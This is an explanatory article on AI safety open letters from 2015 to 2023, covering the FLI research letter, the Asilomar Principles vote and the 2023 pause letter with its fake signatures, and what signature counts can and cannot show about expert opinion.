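# Open letters and signature counts in AI safety debates

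## The 2015 research letter and the 2017 Asilomar Principles

Since January 2015, researchers and campaigners who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have written a series of open letters, and have pointed to the number and standing of the signatories as evidence that many people share the worry. Numbers mattered because in the late 2000s most people who heard that AI might one day endanger humanity thought the idea was an obsession of internet cranks. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, found that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public took the problem seriously in private. Their concern was not common knowledge, which requires that everyone know a thing, know that the others know it, and so on. A public list of names can create common knowledge in a way that private conversations mostly can't.

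A signature count is the number of names an organiser reports for a letter on a given date. A pollster picks a population, asks it a question, and records the yeses, the noes and the people who never replied, whereas the organiser of a letter records only the yeses. People also decide for themselves whether to be counted, which creates a bias called self-selection. The count has no denominator, meaning the number of people who could have signed, so ten thousand signatures could be nearly everyone who saw the letter or one reader in a thousand.

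### The letter of January 2015

The first letter followed a closed meeting. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), roughly 70 researchers met at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2 January 2015 for a three-day conference on AI safety. The host was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded the year before to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. FLI circulated a letter among those present, and Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it to the public on 11 January. (FLI's page for the letter now carries the date 28 October 2015, more than nine months after the release.)

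The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is four paragraphs long and mild in tone. The phrase "broad consensus" applies only to the claims that AI research is progressing steadily and that its impact on society will probably grow. The signatories then recommend more research on making capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and conclude that such research is important and timely. The letter's most negative phrase is "potential pitfalls", and it does not mention risk, danger or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).

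In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, the document attached to the 2015 letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) begin with near-term matters: forecasting which jobs will disappear, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and ways to prove that software does what its designers intended. They discuss AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks only in the long-term section, where their argument is conditional. They write that researchers' estimates of the chance of success "vary widely", but that few would confidently call it negligible. They argue that a non-negligible chance is enough to justify a modest research budget, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. A researcher could accept all of this and still think superintelligence very unlikely.

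Press coverage often made the letter sound more alarming than it was. BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* mixed quotations from the letter with the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark, from an interview the month before, that AI could "spell the end of the human race". CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) opened with a supercomputer that might enslave mankind. TechCentral.ie also put the warning in its headline, *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI* (2015). Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who helped write the letter, told Popular Science that it was partly meant to calm this sort of coverage. Selman said a takeover by superintelligent machines was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, an FLI co-founder, was alarmed by the headlines and said the aim was to show that AI researchers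 are responsible people.

The reporters got the letter's text wrong, but they were less wrong about some of the people behind it. Days after the release, Elon Musk, a signatory, gave FLI $10 million for research and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Popular Science had to add a note acknowledging that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded FLI, had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who feared for human survival and people who thought the press was smearing their field with such talk. Wording that both groups can sign suits that purpose, but it also means that a signature doesn't show which group the signatory belongs to.

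A small poll from the same weeks suggests how far apart the two positions were. Staff of the University of Georgia's AI institute polled students, faculty, alumni and associates by email for the university's *AI Newsletter* (2015) and got a little over 70 replies. Of those who replied, 66% said it was now worthwhile to fund research into AI's possible negative effects on society, which is close to what the letter recommends, and 32% said AI would at some point pose a significant threat to human existence. Among the 11 current and former faculty members who replied, seven backed the research and about nine rejected the threat. The poll was unscientific, as the newsletter's writers said, but it shows how a person could honestly sign the letter and disagree with nearly every headline about it.

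The number of signatures grew quickly at first, then slowly. On 11 January, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reported over 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers, about as many people as had met in Puerto Rico. Within days, the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) reported "hundreds". A University of Georgia newsletter from the same winter gave a figure of over 6,000 and noted that "anyone can sign online". The count jumped because the web form accepted any name, regardless of expertise. By the end of the year, there were nearly 7,000 signatures. In 2026, FLI's page lists 11,251 at the top and "over 8,000" in an older line further down.

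A reprint of the letter in *AI Magazine* gives some indication of what the later names added. The magazine is published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, and its winter 2015 issue carried the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In a note, the editor wrote that signatories described themselves as computer scientists and engineers but also as students, artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. The editor then printed a little over a hundred of the earliest names in the order of signing. They include the president of AAAI at the time, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work underlies most of modern AI.

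Those first hundred names provide almost all of the letter's evidence that leading AI researchers support safety research. They also account for whatever common knowledge the letter created within the field, because a professor reading the list would recognise colleagues on it. The next 11,000 names are evidence instead that the idea appealed to a fair number of people who came across the form. Nobody can tell from the total how many of them work in AI.

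### Etzioni's survey and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was fifteenth on the list. He thought researchers were much less worried than the news suggested, and he tried to measure how worried they were. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes the design. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, a rank for people with long and significant records in the field. The survey quoted the definition of superintelligence by Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a 2014 book on its dangers, and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

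Eighty fellows (41%) replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and counted the last two groups, 92.5% of the replies, in that category. He concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few of the people who should know think AI is a threat to humanity.

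The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive but reported their answers as opinions about its danger. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey and was surprised that this was counted as a lack of concern. They argued that most people who accept that climate change is dangerous don't stop worrying because its worst effects are decades away. The same survey results would also have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

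They were right on all of this, but their own evidence was weaker than they made it sound. They wrote that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about the threat, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But only 29 of that hundred answered, a lower response rate than Etzioni's. They were among 170 respondents in Bostrom's whole survey, and the largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees already took human-level machines seriously.

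Surveys suffer from self-selection too. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, ignored an invitation to a more recent survey and suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that non-respondents like her may skew the results. But critics of a survey can see this problem and argue about its size. We know that 113 people didn't reply to Etzioni's survey and that 20 answered "never". We also know the exact question, which let Dafoe and Russell show that it didn't support his conclusion.

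In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that scientists should judge claims about AI risk on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom. The 2015 letter, on which Russell's name appears first, would not have helped either side, and neither the reply nor the response mentions it.

### Asilomar

In January 2017 FLI held a second, larger conference, at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California. This time the organisers wanted more than a general recommendation, and they used something closer to a vote. The stated purpose, in Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), was to discern the AI community's "shared vision for AI, should it exist". The procedure went like this:

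1. FLI staff read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage the technology.
2. They boiled the list down to draft principles by looking for places where the views overlapped.
3. Before the meeting they surveyed the attendees, who suggested changes and additions, and revised the draft heavily.
4. At the meeting, small breakout groups discussed the draft. They wrote new principles, improved old ones, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one.
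5. FLI surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle.
6. FLI kept only what at least 90% of participants supported. Twenty-three principles survived.

The Asilomar vote is a much better record of opinion than a web form, because the group of voters was known, people could say no, and the threshold was high. But a 90% rule guarantees agreement on whatever is left at the end. If a room is split on whether human-level AI is near, or whether governments should license it, any principle that takes a side fails, and the final document shows no sign of the split. Step 2 had also filtered for overlap before anybody voted. FLI's account of the process gives neither the number of versions that failed nor their wording, so readers can't tell how much disagreement there was.

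Each principle had at least 90% support, but this does not mean that 90% of people supported the whole list. Somewhat more than 100 people attended. If the number were exactly 100, each principle could have had up to ten opponents, which allows 230 objections across the 23 principles, enough for every person to have rejected two. The same ten people might instead have objected to every principle, or nobody might have objected to any. The published results are consistent with all three cases.

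Principle 19, "Capability Caution", shows the kind of statement that survived the filter. It begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities. Participants could agree on it because it acknowledges their disagreement. FLI published comments on it from two signatories. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who had also signed the 2015 letter, agreed that a scientist should avoid unjustified assumptions. But Weld was bothered that the principle "seems to be implicitly saying that there is an immediate danger" of superhuman AI, which Weld considered a distraction from bigger and nearer problems such as job loss and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the same sentence as a reason to assume that AI will become maximally capable and to prepare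 for that. Both are counted as signatories of principle 19, so anyone who cites it as proof that researchers fear superintelligence is counting Weld as a supporter of an idea Weld objected to.

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the list of signatories to the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) to the public. Anyone can add a name through a form on the page, which gives an email address for people who think they were listed by mistake but describes no check on names before they go up. The total stands at 5,720. The most recent split on record is 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, so about 31% of the signatories are listed as researchers. An older line on the page divides an earlier total into 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. Even most of the researchers cannot have been at Asilomar, so their signatures show approval of a finished text, not a vote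 in shaping it.

The later split comes from a resolution of the California legislature. AGORA's archive entry, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), dates the resolution's proposal to June 2023 and its enactment to November 2024. In the resolution, the legislature "expresses its support" for the 23 principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy, and cites the signatures as one of its reasons. The drafters made one change to FLI's description. They described the 3,923 people whom FLI calls "others" as "leaders in government, industry, and academia from across the globe". Some of them certainly are leaders, but the form doesn't require signatories to be, and a legislator reading the resolution would have no way to know that.

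FLI also used this endorsement in its 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Blue and Hogan (2024) point out in *Getting democracy wrong* that the letter appeals to the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar Principles. It quotes principle 20, which says that people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". The quotation is fair, and 5,720 signatures may well count as wide endorsement by the standards of such documents. Still, none of the 23 principles mentions a pause. The nearest is principle 5, which says that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. People who agreed in 2017 that AI deserves careful management had not taken a position on stopping work on it in 2023, which the word "widely-endorsed" makes easy to forget.

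Blue and Hogan's larger complaint is about who attended. The name Asilomar recalls a 1975 meeting at the same site, where about 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, wrote safety guidelines for the new technique of recombinant DNA. Critics of that meeting have long said that it let experts settle a public question among themselves. Blue and Hogan think FLI repeated the mistake and made it worse, because the 1975 organisers were publicly funded scientists, while many of FLI's guests had financial interests in AI. The conference was by invitation, and neither the attendees nor the signatories included well-known critics of present-day AI such as Emily Bender, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, Safiya Noble and Meredith Whittaker. Blue and Hogan conclude that the process promoted longtermism (the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now), excluded the public,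 and strengthened industry's hold on AI policy.

Parts of this don't hold up well. They give attendance as over 1,000, which is probably a slip for a little over 100. They also list among the absent the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded only in 2021. And the charge that the principles turn attention away from existing harms is too strong for a list in which only five of 23 items come under "Longer-term Issues" and others cover personal data, lethal weapons and the use of AI in courts. (No principle mentions discrimination, though, and that was the main subject of several of the researchers they name.)

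The point about invitations seems right insofar as it limits what we can conclude from the vote. FLI set out to find the shared vision of "the AI community", and then chose which members of that community would vote. Agreement among ninety percent of the guests would reflect the views of AI researchers in general only if the guests resembled them, and FLI had picked people for their interest in the subject or their prominence. Inviting Gebru or Buolamwini might have changed the wording of some principles, led to the rejection of a few, or changed very little, and there is no way to find out now.

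Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher in Madison, Wisconsin, signed the 2015 letter and took part in the Puerto Rico meeting, but was not among the guests at Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) credited the 23 principles with many good intentions but objected that they would not oblige anyone to tell the public what an advanced AI system is for and how it works. Two principles do ask for transparency, but only about the causes of harm and about decisions in court. Hibbard had argued for a broader rule in a 2016 article with David Hanson and Ben Goertzel, and wrote that any of the three could have made the case at Asilomar if FLI had invited them. He wrote of the principles, "Signing them indicates acceptance of this omission and hence I will not sign," a refusal that FLI's page has no place to record.

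## The March 2023 pause letter and its fake signatures

An AI company could endorse the 2015 letter and the Asilomar Principles without changing anything it did, but the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked companies to stop some of their work. It called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released on 14 March. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies couldn't arrange that quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

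Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with independent audits, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI-generated content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Companies could keep selling and improving their existing models.

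Parts of the request were vague. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted that the letter doesn't define a model's power or explain how anyone would verify a pause. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered the first point in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where it suggested a limit on the computing power used in a training run. Still, the request was concrete enough that a signature from the head of an AI company would have been news, which gave people a reason to fake one.

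FLI staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. According to the FAQ, the other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI, but Max Tegmark said Musk had no part in the drafting (Asia Business Daily, *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*). In *Why They're Worried*, a student project at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) write that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publication and got their signatures.

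The letter is dated 22 March, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, marked its first anniversary on that day. The public first saw it on Tuesday 28 March. FLI had given it to journalists under an embargo, which probably ended when Perrigo (2023) published *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* in TIME at 12:01 a.m. New York time on 29 March. But somebody had already shared the letter on social media, and Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) puts the count at over 1,100 signatories on Tuesday night.

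### How the false names appeared

FLI again let anyone sign through a web form. This time names went straight onto the public list, and staff removed false ones when they noticed them or somebody complained.

Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, published in the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, gives the clearest account of what followed. While the letter was still under embargo, the names of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates were at the top of the list. Gorrell emailed FLI that night. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president, replied that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and "tightened our vetting process" as soon as it learned of them. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo lifted, when the letter was spreading on Twitter. The next day the rapper Ja Rule seemed to have signed too.

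Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, found another fake signature on 29 March: "John Wick, The Continental, Massage therapist", after the film assassin played by Keanu Reeves. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported fake signatures in the names of Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Xi's entry misspelled "People's" in the name of the country. LeCun's was easier to believe because he had signed the 2015 letter, and he had to announce on Twitter that this signature was false. None of the reports gives a time for the Xi and LeCun entries, so they may have gone up before or after the embargo ended.

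FLI then stopped displaying new names. It wrote in a notice above the list that it was still collecting signatures but needed time to catch up on vetting, and that it had directly verified the names near the top.

In its FAQ of 31 March, FLI blamed an early leak on social media, saying that some people were "incorrectly and maliciously added" before it was ready to publish the letter widely. The leak could explain the first Altman entry and the Gates entry, but not Altman's return, Ja Rule or John Wick. Reporters saw those three after the embargo ended and, in Altman's case, after FLI said it had tightened its checks. The leak also doesn't explain why the form published names that nobody had looked at, and without it pranksters would still have found the page on Wednesday instead of Tuesday.

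### Checking before or after publication

People who worried about AI were among the first to complain. In *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, one commenter described the stricter checks used for an earlier petition supporting the blogger Scott Alexander. Two organisers read every name before it went up and held back any they were unsure about until they had asked around or thought it over. They looked at new submissions every hour or two, so names appeared in batches. This kept a number of fakes off the list. The commenter thought emailing prominent signatories of the pause letter would have delayed their names by 6 to 48 hours.

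Checking signatures before publishing them slows down a campaign that wants its list to grow while journalists are watching. If 30,000 people sign and a reviewer spends half a minute on each, the work takes 250 hours. But the Future of Life Institute didn't need 30,000 names on the first day. It had spent weeks collecting signatures from well-known researchers, and it could have published those first and held the rest. It did roughly that when it froze the list, but by then the fakes were in the news.

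The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now explains in a note on its signatory lists that all published signatures go through email confirmation, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its data vetting team. For a "verified" signature, FLI has also been in direct contact with the person, or the person has publicly stated, on a web page readers can visit, that they signed.

These checks would probably have stopped most of the entries that caused trouble in March 2023. Email confirmation shows only that someone controls an email address, and anyone can open a free account in Bill Gates's name, so the human reviewer has to catch fake entries like that. A reviewer will be suspicious of Gates or Xi Jinping but has little reason to doubt an unknown software engineer, so a false entry of that kind could stay on the list for years.

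### The totals

Reported counts of the letter's signatures vary widely and don't rise steadily over time. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800 on the Friday after release, while Vice gave more than 30,000 the same week.

| Date | Reported total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Daily Nous |
| Week of release | more than 30,000 | Vice |
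| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters |
| Spring 2023 | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| March 2024 | more than 30,000 | Aguirre |
| 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |

The frozen list probably explains the first contradiction. FLI went on collecting names that it didn't display, so a reporter who counted the page would get a number near 1,800, and one who asked FLI how many people had signed could get 30,000. FLI's own FAQ points the same way. It claims over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which is already more people than Reuters reported in total. (FLI kept updating the FAQ, so those figures may be later than its date of 31 March.)

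The drop from over 50,000 to 31,810 could have the same cause. Struckman and Kupiec may have used a count of all form submissions, while FLI may have published only those that passed its checks. If so, FLI left out more than 18,000 submissions, over a third of the total. But Struckman and Kupiec cite no source for their figure, FLI published its total without a count of rejected names, and no other source confirms or rules out this explanation. Even if it is right, the rejected submissions wouldn't all be from impostors, because they would include people who signed twice or never clicked the link in the confirmation email.

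The Future of Life Institute has also described the signatories in different ways. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) describes them as "more than 30,000 experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders". Six months later Aguirre wrote of 30,000 "individuals", including eminent AI experts and executives. Aguirre's description is the accurate one, because anybody could sign the letter. The earlier wording makes every signatory an expert or leader, much as the California legislature did with the "others" who signed the Asilomar Principles.

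### How many were false, and how much it mattered

Reporters identified at least six false names: Altman, Gates, Xi, LeCun, Ja Rule and John Wick. That was about one in 180 of the roughly 1,100 names displayed at the time. The true number was probably higher, because journalists are more likely to notice false signatures when the names are famous. Perrigo wrote that TIME had not been able to verify that all the signatures were genuine. Emailing a few hundred randomly chosen signatories to ask whether they had signed would have been a modest check, but neither FLI nor its critics reported doing this. Struckman and Kupiec came closest when they wrote to 143 early signatories to ask about their reasons. Thirty-seven replied with an interview or a completed form, so at least those signatures were real.

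A handful of fakes among tens of thousands of signatures barely changes the total, but it can make people distrust the whole list. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that some of the names had shocked them, and that they didn't trust any of the list because it was "basically impossible to vet". The evidence doesn't justify distrusting every name, since a fake Ja Rule signature doesn't show whether Stuart Russell signed. But a reader who saw both Altman's and Bengio's names on 28 March had no way to tell which signature was real.

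The false Altman entry was the worst of them because it made the head of OpenAI appear to be asking OpenAI to stop. Altman did not sign the letter and criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported when he signed a different statement two months later. Deleting a false entry doesn't undo its effects, as one LessWrong commenter pointed out about LeCun, who had already heard about the false signature by the time FLI removed it.

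The fake signatures also made the letter less effective at creating common knowledge. After a week of stories about fake signatures from Xi Jinping and John Wick, even a professor who knew that Bengio had signed had reason to wonder whether colleagues believed he had.

In response, FLI told Vice that it had verified signatories "through direct communication", and its FAQ says that everybody at the top of the list is genuine. Outside evidence supports this for the best-known signatories. Gorrell reports that a Reuters journalist confirmed the signatures of Musk and of Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI. Mila, Bengio's institute, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

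One person in the LessWrong thread argued that if the top 40 names were sound, the damage should stay fairly small. Another answered that those names had "definitely" not been validated when the letter went up. Both seem right, but at different times, because Altman and Gates were listed at the top on 28 March, so FLI's assurance was false then, but it was probably true by 31 March. Anyone citing the letter as evidence of expert concern can therefore rely on Bengio's and Russell's signatures, whether or not the other 31,000 names are real.

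Climate campaigners had a similar argument 25 years earlier over the Oregon Petition, which the chemist Arthur Robinson launched in 1998 to urge the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Its organisers eventually claimed 31,487 American signatories with science degrees, including 9,029 with doctorates. Early on, someone added "Dr. Geri Halliwell", the name of a Spice Girls singer, and Robinson said that with thousands of signatures coming in there was no way to filter out a fake. In 2001 *Scientific American* ran a check that the pause letter never had, taking a random sample of 30 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science. It identified 26 of them, of whom eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign, three didn't remember it, one had died, and five didn't answer. Signatories were supposed to hold a science degree,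 and the website Skeptical Science put the number of Americans who had earned a suitable one since 1970 at about 10.6 million, which makes the signatories 0.3% of those eligible. That percentage is a poor measure of support, because most of the 10.6 million never received the petition card and nobody knows how many recipients threw it away.

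## What the pause letter's genuine signatories believed

A real signature doesn't show what the signatory thought of the text, so in spring 2023 Struckman and Kupiec asked signatories directly. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, because a message from a fellow MIT address was sure to reach the inbox. They offered a 30-minute interview or one of two online forms. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 replied, 21 of whom gave interviews. They lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

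### The MIT interviews

Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause, and several thought it was the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research firm, didn't believe that "anybody that signed that letter would actually expect" one. A large majority also didn't "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter, as one anonymous signatory put it. (The students' sentence could mean only that fewer than a large majority envisioned it, but they write later that just "a few" shared the letter's focus on human survival.)

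Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University also signed, but thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

They signed mostly because of what they expected the letter to do. Vardi saw it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates expected the letter to make an impression on the public because of its main signatories. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", which they needed because none trusted the others to slow down too. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach governments: "A thousand signatures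 won't make a difference. Regulators will." Joe Kwon, a researcher who works on making models behave as expected, would be happy with the public attention even if the moratorium failed.

Their worries varied just as much. Most mentioned job losses. Others mentioned propaganda, fraud with cloned voices, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, or the power of a few large companies. Winfield was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for content moderators in Kenya. James Koppel, a software researcher, feared extinction and argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing", although the letter he signed asked them to stop training their largest models. He wanted regulators to be able to inspect training data and methods.

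What all of them shared was the view that companies were developing AI too fast. None thought the free market could manage it alone.

The study has many limitations, most of which it acknowledges. It is a course paper without peer review, based on a small group of people who chose to sign and then chose to reply. It isn't obvious which way the choice to reply biases the results. Signatories with doubts may be more likely to reply because they have more to explain, or less likely because they are embarrassed. The one person quoted who hadn't signed, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, talked about his career and not about why he didn't sign.

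The forms asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether a moratorium was necessary, whether it would happen, whether the letter reflected their own thoughts and whether the signatories were largely unified. Struckman and Kupiec chart the answers in an appendix, but they state their main findings in phrases such as "almost none" and "more than a few", which are hard to compare with anything. Most of the conversations also took place in late April and early May, when it was already clear that no company was going to pause, so people could easily say they had never expected a pause.

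Still, even without a representative sample, Vardi's case is enough to show that not everyone who signed the letter agreed with it. But the study can't show how many of the tens of thousands who signed later, most of them through a web form and without a personal invitation, were like Vardi and how many were like Koppel.

### What their signatures support

Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, explained his decision to sign by saying that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". This seems a sensible way to decide, but if other signatories did the same, the number of signatures doesn't show how many of them agreed with any particular claim in the letter.

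Suppose a letter makes ten claims, and people sign if they accept at least six. If 30,000 people sign, the average claim has at least 18,000 supporters. But any particular claim might have none, because all 30,000 could accept the same six and reject the other four. Vardi wouldn't have met even this threshold, so his signature is evidence that he thought publishing the letter would do some good, but only weak evidence that he agreed with its contents.

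A signature count is evidence only for the views the signatories share. Among the 37, the shared view was that development was moving too fast, which is worth knowing because many of them build or study these systems for a living. The count isn't evidence for each sentence of the letter, just as Dan Weld's signature at Asilomar wasn't evidence that he feared superintelligence.

The wording of the pause letter made this problem worse. In its most alarming passage, the Future of Life Institute asked, without answering, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who collected responses to the letter in the days after its release, complained that it mixed worries about jobs and propaganda with the very different worry that humans might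 lose control of the future. He was confident that the drafters had done this on purpose, since a pause would help with both. Combining these worries also made it possible for both Winfield and Koppel to sign the letter.

### People who shared the worry and didn't sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to argue that AI could kill everyone, did not sign the letter. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who signed, but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". His colleague Nate Soares also thought it didn't go far enough, but signed it as a step in the right direction. Their views on AI were nearly the same, yet anyone relying on the list of signatories would put them on opposite sides.

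Commenters on LessWrong had other reasons for not signing. One thought a pause would be "pretty good if attained" and would have signed a letter that asked only for that. But this person didn't believe that any audit could show a future system to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and imagined the companies pausing, agreeing on some protocols and declaring them sufficient. A signatory who then objected that no such protocols exist could expect to be asked why they had signed a letter saying they could be written. Another person pointed out that the letter asks for *at least* six months, so a signatory could support a much longer pause. The commenter conceded this but, after sleeping on it, still didn't sign, partly because the letter called for governments to step in.

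This rule is much stricter than Rosman's. People who follow it sign only what they would defend line by line, so they are likely to be missing from any long letter, and the list will overrepresent people who are relaxed about wording.

Others thought the pause would backfire. One commenter wanted dangerous AI to arrive as late as possible, but expected that researchers who couldn't train larger models would look for ways to get more out of small ones. He considered that the more dangerous kind of progress. Another argued that OpenAI's large lead over its competitors gave it room to slow down later, and that a pause would use up six months of that lead and might leave several companies about even.

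The researcher Carl Shulman, who didn't sign either, objected to the timing. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he argued that extra months will matter most once AI can automate its own improvement, when six months for safety work instead of two could make an enormous difference. On this view, campaigners who use up their political influence on an early pause may not have it when they need it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another critic in Mowshowitz's collection, worried that the letter was a false alarm that would make people take later warnings less seriously. Mowshowitz welcomed the letter but declined to sign.

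Some people didn't sign because they weren't worried. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, saw little risk from human-level AI. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought the letter asked for too little, and some people never heard of it. The list of signatures doesn't distinguish these groups, so a missing name is weak evidence that the person disagreed about the danger.

### The cited researchers and the AAAI presidents

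The letter also relied on the authority of people who hadn't signed it, by citing 12 pieces of research. Four of the researchers it cited objected, Reuters reported. Three of them, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the harms of large language models. Mitchell said that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited FLI's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had written about how present-day AI could affect decisions on climate change and nuclear war. She objected that AI doesn't need to reach human-level intelligence to make such risks worse.

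Max Tegmark of FLI replied that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". That is a fair account of how citations work. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was also cited and stood by the letter. But readers could easily have mistaken the footnotes for support of the letter, so it helped that the researchers said they were not.

The critics' views were closer to those of many signatories than their dispute over the letter suggests. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Bender agreed that the companies were in an out-of-control race, but not that anyone had built a digital mind. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported a joint statement in which she, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major wrote that "it is indeed time to act". They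 wanted action against companies that exploit people and concentrate power. Winfield told the MIT students much the same thing, and Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people should deal with the "clear and present danger". Winfield and Vardi signed, while Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Judging by the interviews, the two signatories and the critics differed less in their views of AI than in their willingness to put their names to FLI's description of it.

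Soon afterwards, 19 current, incoming and past presidents of AAAI published their own letter, which does not mention a pause. In it they offer "a balanced perspective", praising AI's uses in medicine and weather forecasting and listing errors, bias, lost privacy, misuse and effects on jobs among its problems. They ask governments to fund research on large models and to "insightfully regulate applications", and ask companies to give university researchers access to their models.

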